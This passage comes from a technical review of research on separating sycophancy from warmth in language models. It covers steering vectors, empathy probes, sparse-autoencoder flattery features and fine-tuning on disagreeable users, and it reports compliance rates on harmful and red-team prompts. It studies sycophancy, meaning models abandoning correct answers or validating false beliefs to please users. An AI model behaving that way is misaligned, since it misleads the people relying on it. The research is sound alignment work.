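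The drop in sycophancy is harder to interpret. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50 if users' opinions were evenly split, but so would a model that answered at random. Steering could plausibly have made the answers more random. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted their sycophancy vector from the larger Llama 2 13B, the average probability it assigned to the right answer on two-choice general-knowledge questions fell from 0.63 to 0.58, where guessing would give 0.50. More random answers alone can't explain the change in warmth, because they would have moved the warmth score towards 50, not down to 26.5.

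Steering towards warmth raised warmth by 4.5 points without raising sycophancy, but this is weak evidence that the two can be separated. Every score is a multiple of half a point, so there were probably 200 test questions, and the rise in warmth would be nine of them. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is nearly 5 points, about as large as the rise. Sycophancy was already at 85.0, so it had little room to rise.

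The combined run that used plain addition avoids that ceiling. Compared with steering away from sycophancy alone, adding the warmth vector raised warmth by 3.5 points and sycophancy by 5.5. Both changes could be noise, and they aren't evidence that the vector raises warmth more than sycophancy. A different layer might work better for warmth, because the researchers steered at the one Panickssery and colleagues had chosen by testing seven other behaviours.

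### Why opposite pushes cancel

Part of the difficulty is geometric. Suppose the sycophancy direction is u₁ = (1, 0) and the warmth direction is u₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. Subtracting the first and adding the second gives

−u₁ + u₂ = (−0.2, 0.6).

The projection of this step on u₁ is −0.2, and its projection on u₂ is −0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = +0.2. Each push has undone 80% of the other. To lower the sycophancy projection by a full unit and raise the warmth projection by a full unit, the step a·u₁ + b·u₂ has to satisfy two equations:

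a + 0.8b = −1

0.8a + b = 1.

The solution is a = −5 and b = 5. The resulting step is (−1, 3), which has length √10, or about 3.16. If the two directions were perpendicular, the solution would be a = −1 and b = 1, and the step would have length √2, or about 1.41.

For any cosine c below 1, the same equations give a = −1/(1 − c) and b = 1/(1 − c). The squared length of the step is a² + b² + 2abc, which is (2 − 2c)/(1 − c)², so

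length = √(2 / (1 − c)).

If the cosine between the warmth and sycophancy directions is 0.5, the required step has length 2. If the cosine is 0.95, the length rises to 6.32. A negative cosine makes the task easier, because moving the activation away from sycophancy also moves it towards warmth.

Steering too strongly damages the text. Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength of their steering after larger multipliers made the replies worse. Ogasawara and colleagues looked for the range of strengths over which each vector worked best, then rescaled the vector so that −1 and +1 marked the ends of that range. In their tests on power-seeking, for example, the score peaked at about half the original strength and fell beyond that. If a vector is useful only up to a strength of about 1, a strength of 5 is too high to use.

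The paper doesn't report the cosine between its warmth and sycophancy vectors, but cancellation can't fully explain the result. If the two vectors were equally effective, plain addition would have left both scores close to where they started. Instead, both scores fell by more than 30 points, almost as far as when the researchers only subtracted sycophancy. The sycophancy vector evidently had a much stronger effect than the warmth vector.

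### Setting a trait instead of pushing it

Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Ogasawara and colleagues propose parameterized steering, which moves each activation to a chosen position along the direction. Let p₋ and p₊ be the average positions of the examples without and with the trait. For a chosen strength α, the target position is

t = (1 − α)/2 × p₋ + (1 + α)/2 × p₊,

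and the steered activation is

x′ = x + (t − x · u)u.

Suppose that non-sycophantic examples average 2 along the sycophancy direction and sycophantic ones average 6. An ordinary push of −2 would move activations at 3 and 5 to 1 and 3. Parameterized steering with a strength of α = −1 moves both to 2, and repeating it changes nothing. With α = 0, both move to 4, halfway between the averages. Setting the value directly makes α easier to interpret and avoids pushing an activation that is already at the target.

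It creates a new problem when the directions for two traits overlap. With u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example, setting the sycophancy projection to −1 moves an activation from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), where the warmth projection is −0.8. Setting warmth to +1 then requires 1.8 steps along u₂, which moves the activation to (0.44, 1.08). The sycophancy projection is now +0.44, higher than the 0 it had before either adjustment.

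### What the new coordinates change

To remove this dependence on order, Ogasawara and colleagues change the coordinates. They write each activation as

x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r,

where r is perpendicular to both directions. They adjust z₁ and z₂, leave r alone, and convert the result back to an ordinary activation. Changing z₁ doesn't affect z₂, so the order no longer matters.

However, z₁ and z₂ are amounts of each vector, not projections onto them. Adding −u₁ + u₂ changes z₁ by −1 and z₂ by +1, but it changes the projections onto u₁ and u₂ by only −0.2 and +0.2. Using these coordinates changes how we describe the overlap but doesn't remove it.

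This makes the paper's "orthogonal" addition puzzling. The paper never defines it separately, but its appendix allows a researcher to steer by adding to the new coordinates. Adding a to z₁ and b to z₂ gives

(z₁ + a)u₁ + (z₂ + b)u₂ + r = x + a·u₁ + b·u₂,

which is plain addition. With the same strengths, the two methods would have to give identical scores, but the reported warmth scores are 30.0 and 42.0. That gap of 12 points is about 24 questions, probably too many to be chance. The researchers must have used different strengths or a different operation.

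Another part of the appendix describes orthogonalization as subtracting from one vector its projection onto the other, as *The Geometry of Yes* did with emotion directions. This does change the step, and the result depends on which vector the researcher alters. The table compares the options for u₁ and u₂, with each altered vector rescaled to length 1.

| Step | Change in sycophancy projection | Change in warmth projection | Length |
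|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, −u₁ + u₂ | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.63 |
| Remove the sycophancy part from warmth first | −1 | −0.2 | 1.41 |
| Remove the warmth part from sycophancy first | +0.2 | +1 | 1.41 |
| Solve for both, −5u₁ + 5u₂ | −1 | +1 | 3.16 |

Orthogonalizing only one vector against the other lets only one of the pushes take full effect. The appendix mentions removing the sycophancy component from the warmth vector, which in this example would leave the activation slightly less warm than before. The 12-point gain isn't good evidence for orthogonalization until the researchers define the additive variant.

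Orthogonal parameterized steering sets z₁ and z₂ to target values instead of adding to them. The step still has the form a·u₁ + b·u₂, so the pushes can still cancel, but a and b now depend on where the activation starts. A colder activation gets a bigger push towards warmth. This method scored 43.0 on warmth, only about two questions better than the additive variant. The paper gives no warmth result for parameterized steering in the original coordinates, so the gain over plain addition could come from setting the traits to target values rather than from the new coordinates.

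Tests on other pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, help separate these effects. The researchers measured how far they could move one trait's score while holding the other's steering at −1 or +1. The table shows the average range for pairs with overlapping directions, and a larger range means better control. The rows use different scales.

| Test | Second trait | Plain addition | Parameterized | Orthogonal parameterized |
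|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, two answers | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| | +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Qwen3 8B, two answers | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| | +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B, free text | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| | +1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |

When Llama 2 answered two-choice questions, most of the improvement came from setting the trait, and the new coordinates added little. In free text, which GPT-5-mini rated, setting the trait in the original coordinates had almost no effect. Setting it in the new coordinates worked, but only 15% to 18% better than plain addition. In Qwen3, the new method did better than plain addition in one condition and worse in the other. None of these tests included warmth or sycophancy, but they are a reason to doubt that the gain in warmth would be as large in free text or in a newer model.

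The new coordinates did remove the order effect. The researchers measured how much one trait's score varied, on average, as they changed the steering of the other. Plain addition gave 1.51. Parameterized steering in the original coordinates gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second. The new coordinates gave 0.83 for both, so removing the order effect meant worse control over the trait set second.

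### Why warm disagreement stays hard to reach

Ogasawara and colleagues found almost no activations in the warm but non-sycophantic region of their plot. They suspect this is because some examples show both traits despite being designed to show only one. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the warmth data, which contains about 500 very warm replies that disagree with the user. The model's activations for these replies apparently fall outside the expected region.

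The sycophancy data may explain these results. Let w be a vector for warmth alone and s a perpendicular vector for agreement. If the sycophantic answers also tended to be friendlier, the difference in means for sycophancy would be s + kw for some positive k. Subtracting it would remove warmth as well as agreement, while adding w would make the model warmer without making it agree more. The first three rows of the results show these effects, although the warmth steering was too weak to be convincing. Even a warm reply that disagreed would score highly on s + kw, which would leave the warm, non-sycophantic region empty.

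If this explanation is correct, the researchers should remove warmth from the sycophancy vector rather than sycophancy from the warmth vector. In the example with u₁ and u₂, adding the unmodified warmth vector would raise the warmth projection by 1 and the original sycophancy projection by 0.2. The 0.2 increase would be misleading because it would come entirely from the warmth mixed into u₁. A counterpart to the warmth dataset would test this explanation by pairing, for each prompt, a reply that agrees with an equally warm reply that disagrees. If subtracting the vector built from these pairs still made Llama 2 colder, the link between warmth and sycophancy would be in the model and not just in the examples.

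Ogasawara and colleagues think some of the entanglement is deeper. After orthogonalization, the average activation for sycophantic answers was still close to the average for cold replies. They take this as a sign that the model's representations of high sycophancy and low warmth overlap in a way that removing a shared linear part can't fix, and they see it as consistent with the loss of warmth. But the inference seems backwards, because if sycophantic and cold examples lie close together, moving away from sycophancy should also move the activation away from coldness. The two averages also come from datasets with different questions and answers, so they could be close for reasons unrelated to either trait. Deeper entanglement remains possible, but this is weak evidence for it.

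Llama 2 may also prefer the very cold replies partly because most of them are shorter, if subtracting sycophancy pushes it towards terseness. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, running from terse replies to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in steering's effects across their 67 behaviours. Length probably isn't the main cause, since they could attribute at most 19% of the side effects they measured to it. Repeating the warmth test on pairs of equal length would be easy.

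The study also lacks a comparison with random directions. Ong and colleagues found that steering with random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. Yang and colleagues compared their sycophancy steering with three random directions of the same size. A similar test on Llama 2 would show how much of the fall in sycophancy from 85.0 to about 50 came from disrupting the model in general.

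### From choosing replies to writing them

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and the 7-billion-parameter version is far behind current models, which may not share its difficulty with warm disagreement. With Pulipaka and colleagues' balanced prompt, for example, GPT-6-Astra usually resisted pressure without neglecting users' feelings. Prompting and steering are different interventions, but a model that can already disagree warmly may be easier to steer toward doing so.

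The test also measures which reply Llama 2 assigns a higher probability, not what it writes, and the two can differ. In Panickssery and colleagues' work, unsteered Llama 2 7B gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.69 on two-answer questions, but GPT-4 rated the sycophancy of its free-form replies at only 0.58 out of 10. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability to 0.62 but raised the rating to 1.26. A loss of warmth on two-answer questions may therefore overstate or understate the loss in conversation.

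One of their examples is more encouraging. A user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector subtracted, Llama 2 7B acknowledges the feeling ("While I understand your enthusiasm for desserts") before explaining that such a diet would be unhealthy. But when another user asks whether it shares a belief in healing crystals, the model steered the same way doesn't acknowledge the user's feelings. It says that it has no personal beliefs and that there is no scientific evidence for healing crystals.

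Other ways of combining traits might work better. *ORBIT* rotates the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions instead of adding to it, so the activation keeps its length. It changes a token's activation only if at least one trait is on the wrong side of zero, and it can raise one trait while suppressing another. Its tests include empathy and sycophancy, but the main experiments raise the selected traits together. Rotation doesn't remove the geometric limit either. If two trait directions have a cosine of c, raising one trait while suppressing the other can achieve at most √((1 − c)/2) of each change per unit of length, which is 0.32 when c is 0.8.

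Steering for more traits at once makes the problem worse. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), models expressed the traits less strongly as more were added, whichever method was used to combine the steering vectors. With four traits, most methods had no effect or the opposite effect. A developer could easily want four, such as warmth, firmness, concision and caution.

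*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) finds a direction for a combination of personality traits from examples of that combination, without assuming that single-trait directions add up to it. The very warm replies that contradict the user could serve as such examples here. If warmth and agreement add in the activations, comparing these replies with cold, agreeing ones would give the warmth direction minus the agreement direction, and the cancellation would return. The approach would help only if the model represents warm disagreement as something more than warmth minus agreement.

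## Probes and sparse features for empathy and flattery

Subtracting the sycophancy vector from Llama 2 also made it colder, perhaps because the examples used to build the vector mixed sycophancy with warmth. Researchers have tried to identify the traits more directly, either by building a probe for empathy or by splitting activations into finer components and looking for one that represents only flattery or only comfort.

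### A probe for putting people first

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) studied three small open models: Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Llama without the usual safety guardrails. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about five game scenarios in which a person's distress competes with a goal, such as collecting coins. They wrote one text in each pair under a system prompt to be compassionate "even when it may conflict with task efficiency", and the other under a prompt to be efficient and treat everything in the scenario as "variables to be optimized". Cadile computed the difference in the models' mean activations between the two kinds of text over 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15.

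At the best layer, the empathy probe had an AUROC of 1 in Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 in Dolphin. Random directions in Phi-3 averaged 0.50, as expected, but 5% of them scored about 0.86 or more. Their standard deviation was 0.24, compared with about 0.11 if the two sets of 15 texts had not really differed. The two kinds of text evidently differ so much that many directions partly separate them, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the probe detects empathy in particular.

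Cadile defines empathy as a willingness to divert from a requested goal to meet someone's need, but emotional validation doesn't require leaving the goal. A model can tell the woman with flu that it sees why she's scared and still answer her question. A game character can also abandon the coins to rescue a stranger without acknowledging anyone's feelings. Because the contrast doesn't vary agreement with anyone's beliefs, the probe also can't show whether empathy and agreement share a direction.

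Cadile suspects that the probe measures "absence of task focus" rather than empathy, because every text in one test had a negative score. The sign is weak evidence, since it depends on where zero lies along the direction. The prompts are better evidence, because one asks for compassion and the other for efficiency, and the difference in means doesn't separate them.

Cadile reports that steering along the direction succeeded 65% of the time in Qwen and 62% in Phi-3. In a scenario about harassment, Qwen wrote "my priority remains task completion" when steered away from empathy and "I cannot ignore someone in distress" when steered towards it. In Dolphin, steering towards empathy succeeded 94% of the time, but steering away from it produced empty replies or strings such as "move move move move".

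In a scenario about suicide, steering succeeded only 50% of the time in Qwen and Phi-3. Cadile interprets this as resistance to steering in a dangerous situation, but it may just be chance. The individual success rates are all multiples of an eighth in Qwen and a tenth in Phi-3, which matches the number of steering strengths he tried in each. If he counted the strengths that moved the reply the intended way, a steering direction with no effect would succeed about half the time.

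### How a probe can detect the wrong thing

A probe trained to separate comforting replies to bereaved people from plain replies to questions about spreadsheets could do so perfectly by detecting that the topic is death. It could also rely on emotional vocabulary, or on length if the comforting replies are longer. A probe that counts emotion words would give "Fear, grief and despair are common symptoms" a score of 3 and "Come here. I've got you." a score of 0, although only the second is comforting.

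Testing on new examples won't reveal the mistake if those examples follow the same pattern. The researcher needs examples that don't follow it, such as a textbook passage about grief, a kind reply about a spreadsheet and a curt reply to a mourner.

Cadile controlled for topic by using the same scenarios for both kinds of text. He also removed 41 empathy-related words from the test texts. Phi-3's AUROC stayed at 1, and the gap between the groups' average scores shrank only from 5.2 to 4.7. The probe therefore doesn't rely only on words like "compassion", but it could still have identified the other texts by words like "objective" and "efficiently".

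The results across models are more worrying. Human ratings of empathy in 12 texts by Phi-3 correlated at 0.71 with the scores from Phi-3's probe, although with so few texts the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.91. For the probes in Qwen and Dolphin, the correlations on the same texts were −0.06 and 0.18. Cadile attributes this to each model storing empathy in different coordinates. However, the three models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so each probe must have been applied to its own model's activations, and a mismatch in coordinates between models wouldn't matter. If all three probes detected empathy, they should have ranked the texts similarly. Either 12 texts are too few to show that similarity, or some of the probes detect something else.

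### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A probe starts from a trait that the researcher has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled text. It rebuilds each activation h as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. If ĥ is the result, training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of active features),

where λ sets the penalty for using more features.

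Take a model with two numbers per activation, where the first rises with warmth and the second with agreement. The dictionary has three features, with directions W = (1, 0), A = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A warm, agreeing reply at (3, 4) has two exact reconstructions:

(3, 4) = 3W + 4A = 5C.

The first uses two features and the second uses only one, so the penalty favours C. A researcher who reads the texts that activate C might label it "supportive". A warm correction at (3, 0) needs only W, with an activation of 3.

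Sparse training favors features that combine traits which usually occur together. If nearly all the warm text also expresses agreement, the dictionary may contain a feature for warm agreement but none for warmth alone, even if the model represents warmth and agreement in perpendicular directions. So finding a feature that mixes the two wouldn't prove that the model itself mixes them.

### Features for flattery, comfort and being spoken to

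The best-known examples come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. In a blog post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison quotes its examples of features related to sycophancy, including features for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and empathy ("yeah, me too"). According to United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, fixing the sycophantic-praise feature at five times its normal level made Claude respond in an exaggerated way. A single sparse feature can therefore affect flattery. The empathy feature is harder to interpret, because "yeah, me too" can express a shared feeling or agreement with a claim.

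Later studies have mostly looked at either agreement or emotion. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses a language model to select sycophancy features by their descriptions, but defines sycophancy as putting agreement with the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy, which leaves out comfort. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also selects features by description, and tracks how their activity changes while a model reasons towards an answer. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trains a probe for sycophancy on the sparse features of Gemma-2 models. The probe was less accurate than one trained on ordinary activations, but most of its weight was on a few features, which made the relevant neurons easier to find.

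*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) identifies sparse features that affect how well a model recognises emotions. A model can recognise fear without acknowledging it, so these aren't features for validation. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) studies emotional support and uses a sparse autoencoder to sort 29,520 sentence-length pieces of text into 128 themes. But people wrote the text, and the autoencoder worked on numerical summaries of it, not on a chatbot's activations as it replied.

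None of these studies changes a feature for warmth and measures agreement, or the reverse. The closest is *No Matter Who You Are*, which changes features for addressivity instead. To find them, the study gave models the same texts with different instructions, such as "Respond to what the user says" or "Continue the following text", and chose the sparse feature whose average activation differed most between instructions. The table shows the effect of steering with the features found this way. The first column shows how often the model abandoned a right answer when the user objected, and the other two show ELEPHANT scores on requests for advice, where zero matches the human rate.

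| Model | Steering | Abandons right answer | Validation | Premise acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 75% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| | Towards addressivity | 85% | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| | Away from addressivity | 74% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 72% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| | Towards addressivity | 75% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| | Away from addressivity | 67% | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Emotional validation, premise acceptance and giving way on facts rose and fell together, while random features had no such effect. This is good evidence that the behaviours share a cause in these models, but it doesn't show that comfort leads to agreement. A model that represents itself as talking to someone may become more comforting and more deferential through separate mechanisms, and a researcher might still be able to block one of them.

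The routes may also differ between models. When the researchers switched off an addressivity feature in Llama, the activation of a sycophancy feature fell by 98% on factual questions, but in Gemma it rose by 11%.

### Averages against sparse features

If sparse features are more specific than averaged directions, they might be better for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the researchers used 144 labelled examples per concept to find directions. A language model then rated the steered replies from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the researchers took the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

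| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Trained probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Sparse feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | not tested |

Difference in means beat sparse features at both detecting concepts and steering, though neither steered well. The trained probe detected concepts as well as difference in means did, but steered worse than the sparse features. Simple word counts detected concepts almost as well as the best methods, even though the test included texts that used the same words in other senses. Vocabulary alone is therefore often enough to reach a high AUROC on texts written by a language model, which is another reason for caution about the empathy probe.

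Most of the detection gap comes from poorly chosen features. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose each sparse feature, the detection score rose to 0.92, but steering didn't improve.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that a feature that detects a concept is often the wrong one for producing it. One feature in their study responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". Another feature makes words like "hair" more likely, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. They therefore gave each feature an output score, which measures whether amplifying the feature after a neutral phrase such as "In my experience," makes its characteristic words more likely.

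Keeping only features with high output scores raised the steering score in Gemma-2-9B to 0.55 at one layer and 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues report this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with Wu and colleagues' figures. In their rerun without the filter, the scores were 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter improved them by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also removes the concepts attached to the discarded features, which may be the harder ones, and a developer who wants to control empathy can't switch to an easier concept.

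The output score may also work better for features that represent nouns than for those that represent ways of treating people. A feature that promotes "sorry" and "hear" might score highly even if it only makes the model use comforting words.

Better labels also make steering with sparse features more effective. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched sparse features to the tags people had put on forum posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, steering came close to the benchmark's results for low-rank fine-tuning but stayed below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. The result shows that some sparse features steer well, but the study kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, so it doesn't show that every trait has such a feature. For empathy or flattery, neither probes nor sparse features have a proven advantage, and the choice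 of examples probably matters at least as much as the choice of method.

### Sycophancy as a mixture of personality traits

Sycophancy can also be divided into personality traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, used the six traits of psychology's HEXACO model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They wrote 200 contrasting pairs for each trait and for sycophancy, and computed differences in means in four Llama and Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters.

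The sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion and had little or no similarity to emotionality. This is weak evidence that sycophancy is separate from empathy, because emotionality in HEXACO also covers fear, anxiety and a need for support. The link with extraversion, which includes enthusiasm and energy, fits Das's finding that steering towards happiness, love and pride increased agreement with false claims. The link could also come from a cheerful style in both sets of examples, and the researchers plan to vary the language more to reduce this overlap.

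A researcher can't tell from cosines alone which traits make up the sycophancy direction. Suppose it were identical to the agreeableness direction, and agreeableness had a cosine of 0.6 with extraversion. Sycophancy would then also have a cosine of 0.6 with extraversion, even though extraversion wasn't one of its components. To identify the components, the researcher would have to fit all the traits at once and then steer with the result.

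Jain and colleagues propose such recipes in a preliminary paper but don't test them. One recipe adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness. They predict that adding the resulting vector will make a model agree more, especially with emotional statements, and that removing it will lead to more polite disagreement. If they are right, a developer could try restoring inquisitiveness while leaving sentimentality alone.

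### Examples graded by degree

Most of these methods compare examples that have a trait with examples that lack it. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, instead used examples with different degrees of sycophancy. They had a model write a neutral reply to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction, giving a scale from −3 to +3.

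The researchers ran the replies through Llama-3.1-8B and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which about 91 are active on a typical input. If m(k) is a feature's average activation at level k, they kept it as a sycophancy feature only if

m(0) ≤ m(1) ≤ m(2) ≤ m(3).

They applied the same rule from 0 down to −3 to find features for the opposite behaviour. The idea is that a feature which rises steadily with the behaviour is more likely to be part of it than one that appears at only one level.

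A classifier using the selected features labeled replies as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting with 98% accuracy. To find out what the features represented, Bohacek and colleagues had a language model rate the replies from 0 to 4 on seven attributes. They correlated each rating with the combined activation of the selected features and with that of equally sized random sets of features. The table shows results for five of the attributes.

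| Attribute | Correlation, selected features | Correlation, random features | Average rating at levels −3, 0 and +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.0, 1.2, 4.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.0, 2.0, 4.0 |
| Politeness | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.1, 2.5, 0.1 |
| Conformity to the user's beliefs | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.3, 1.6, 1.0 |
| Failure to correct | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 |

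These are features for flattery and cheerfulness, not for agreement. This fits the separate praise direction that Vennemeyer and colleagues found by difference in means, but the support is weak because the method had little chance of finding a feature for agreement. The rewrites greatly increased flattery but hardly changed how often the replies failed to correct the user.

The most sycophantic replies were also absurd. One addressed the user as "Dearest Supreme Being", and one of the selected features originally had a label about God's omnipresence. Some of the features may therefore represent grand vocabulary that chatbots rarely use in ordinary conversation.

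Reply length is another possible confound. The rule for selecting features treats each half of the scale separately, and average length falls steadily within both, from 454 tokens at level 0 to 370 at +3 and 351 at −3. A feature that becomes more active in shorter replies could therefore be selected in both directions. Bohacek and colleagues point out that length doesn't rise steadily across the whole scale, since the neutral replies are the longest, but this doesn't rule out a confound within each half.

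Switching off the selected features lowered Llama's average sycophancy score to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for steering with an ordinary averaged vector. With a system prompt against sycophancy, the score was also 0.33. The score combines three ELEPHANT behaviours, including validation, so a model could lower its score just by becoming less comforting.

The same selection method would be more informative if the examples varied in warmth but not in agreement. Ogasawara and colleagues' warmth dataset comes close, but researchers would first have to match its replies for length. They could then switch off the resulting features, and separately amplify them, to test whether changing the model's warmth also changes how often it accepts a false belief.

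## Training examples that pair warmth with limits

Steering vectors and sparse features act on a model after training, but a developer could instead change the training examples. The Oxford researchers suggested adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, and in June 2026 Austin Cheung and Yi Yang tried something similar in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained four small models on conversations between disagreeable users and warm, calming assistants. In most comparisons, these models complied with fewer harmful requests than models with ordinary warmth training. Cheung and Yang did not test whether the models agreed with false beliefs.

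### Learning what goes together

They hypothesize that warmth and compliance are linked because they occur together in training conversations, not because empathy requires giving in. Usually a friendly user asks for something reasonable and a friendly assistant provides it. The training data therefore contains many warm replies that grant a request and few that decline one, so training a model to be warmer may also make it more compliant. If so, developers could weaken the link by adding more warm replies that decline requests.

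Data for emotional support has had a similar gap. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises earlier simulations for portraying only "articulate and cooperative" people seeking help. It draws on 11,066 Reddit dialogues to include people who are blunter and more aggressive.

The same explanation could apply to beliefs. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that if most users in a preference dataset are right, the data rewards agreement for good reasons but may still teach the model to agree with users in general. In the three datasets they graded, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so human preferences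 don't favor false agreement in every dataset.

### Disagreeable users, calm replies

Cheung and Yang chose disagreeableness after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B separately on ten sets of conversations, one for the high and one for the low end of each "Big Five" personality trait. The model complied least with harmful requests after training on the low-agreeableness set. They acknowledge that Llama's reported results may be inflated because they used the same model and test to choose the set, so the results from the other three models are better evidence.

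In this data, the user is the disagreeable one. Making the assistant disagreeable instead might reduce sycophancy more directly. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, and in nine of the models the more agreeable characters agreed with users' opinions more often. But the study's agreeableness score combines sympathy and altruism with trust and a wish to avoid conflict, so a less agreeable assistant might also care less about the user's feelings.

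In their first experiment, Cheung and Yang used 1,431 existing conversations from each of four sources. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of emotional conversations, raised compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 60% to 88% in Mistral-7B. Training on conversations with disagreeable users lowered compliance in all four models, by 2 to 43 points. However, the sources differ in many ways besides the users' manners.

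The second experiment therefore started from a single source, ShareGPT, and GPT-4o rewrote it in three ways:

- Ordinary warmth: the assistant's replies become warm, by the Oxford method, and the users stay as they were.
- Disagreeable users only: the users become sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, and the replies stay as they were.
- Paired: the users become disagreeable and the replies become warm and calming.

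Each rewrite had to preserve the user's request. For example, "Could you help me word a message to my landlord?" might become "Word this message to my landlord, and don't pad it out." In the paired version, the assistant acknowledges the tension without returning the hostility, then helps. When Cheung and Yang checked 100 rewritten examples by hand, at least 95% met each of their criteria.

### Results on four models

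They tested each model on 300 direct harmful requests and 265 red-team prompts, many of them designed to trick a model into complying. The table shows how often each model complied and the change in the Oxford team's warmth score, adjusted for length.

| Model | Training | Direct requests | Red-team prompts | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 95.7% | 87.9% | |
| | Ordinary warmth | 56.3% | 82.3% | +0.030 |
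| | Disagreeable users only | 22.3% | 71.3% | +0.004 |
| | Paired | 27.7% | 71.7% | +0.017 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 60.7% | 78.1% | |
| | Ordinary warmth | 36.0% | 78.1% | +0.028 |
| | Disagreeable users only | 32.3% | 77.0% | −0.004 |
| | Paired | 26.7% | 72.5% | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.3% | 78.5% | |
| | Ordinary warmth | 49.0% | 32.1% | +0.012 |
| | Disagreeable users only | 35.7% | 30.6% | −0.008 |
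| | Paired | 41.3% | 37.7% | +0.022 |
| SmolLM3-3B | None | 38.0% | 67.2% | |
| | Ordinary warmth | 51.7% | 76.6% | +0.008 |
| | Disagreeable users only | 18.0% | 63.8% | +0.009 |
| | Paired | 42.3% | 62.3% | +0.009 |

Training only with disagreeable users made every model safer than ordinary warmth training did, on both tests, but it made Qwen and Mistral colder and Llama only slightly warmer. Paired training made all four models warmer than they started. It also made them safer than ordinary warmth training did in seven of the eight comparisons, all except Qwen on the red-team prompts.

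Only some of these differences are statistically reliable. After correcting for testing four models, Cheung and Yang found that on the direct requests, paired training did significantly better than ordinary warmth training only in Llama. On the red-team prompts, it did so only in Llama and SmolLM3. These tests don't account for differences between training runs or changes in the evaluation. The original Qwen complied with 40% of the direct requests in two of the study's experiments and 51% in the third, although its replies should have been the same each time. That difference is larger than Qwen's 7.7-point gain from paired training.

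Adding warmth also undid some of the safety gain. Paired training raised compliance with direct requests in three models compared with training on disagreeable users alone. Two of those increases are small enough to be due to chance, but SmolLM3's rate rose from 18% to 42%, with no gain in warmth. In Llama and Mistral, paired training added only about half as much warmth as ordinary warmth training, so part of its safety advantage may come from the models being less warm.

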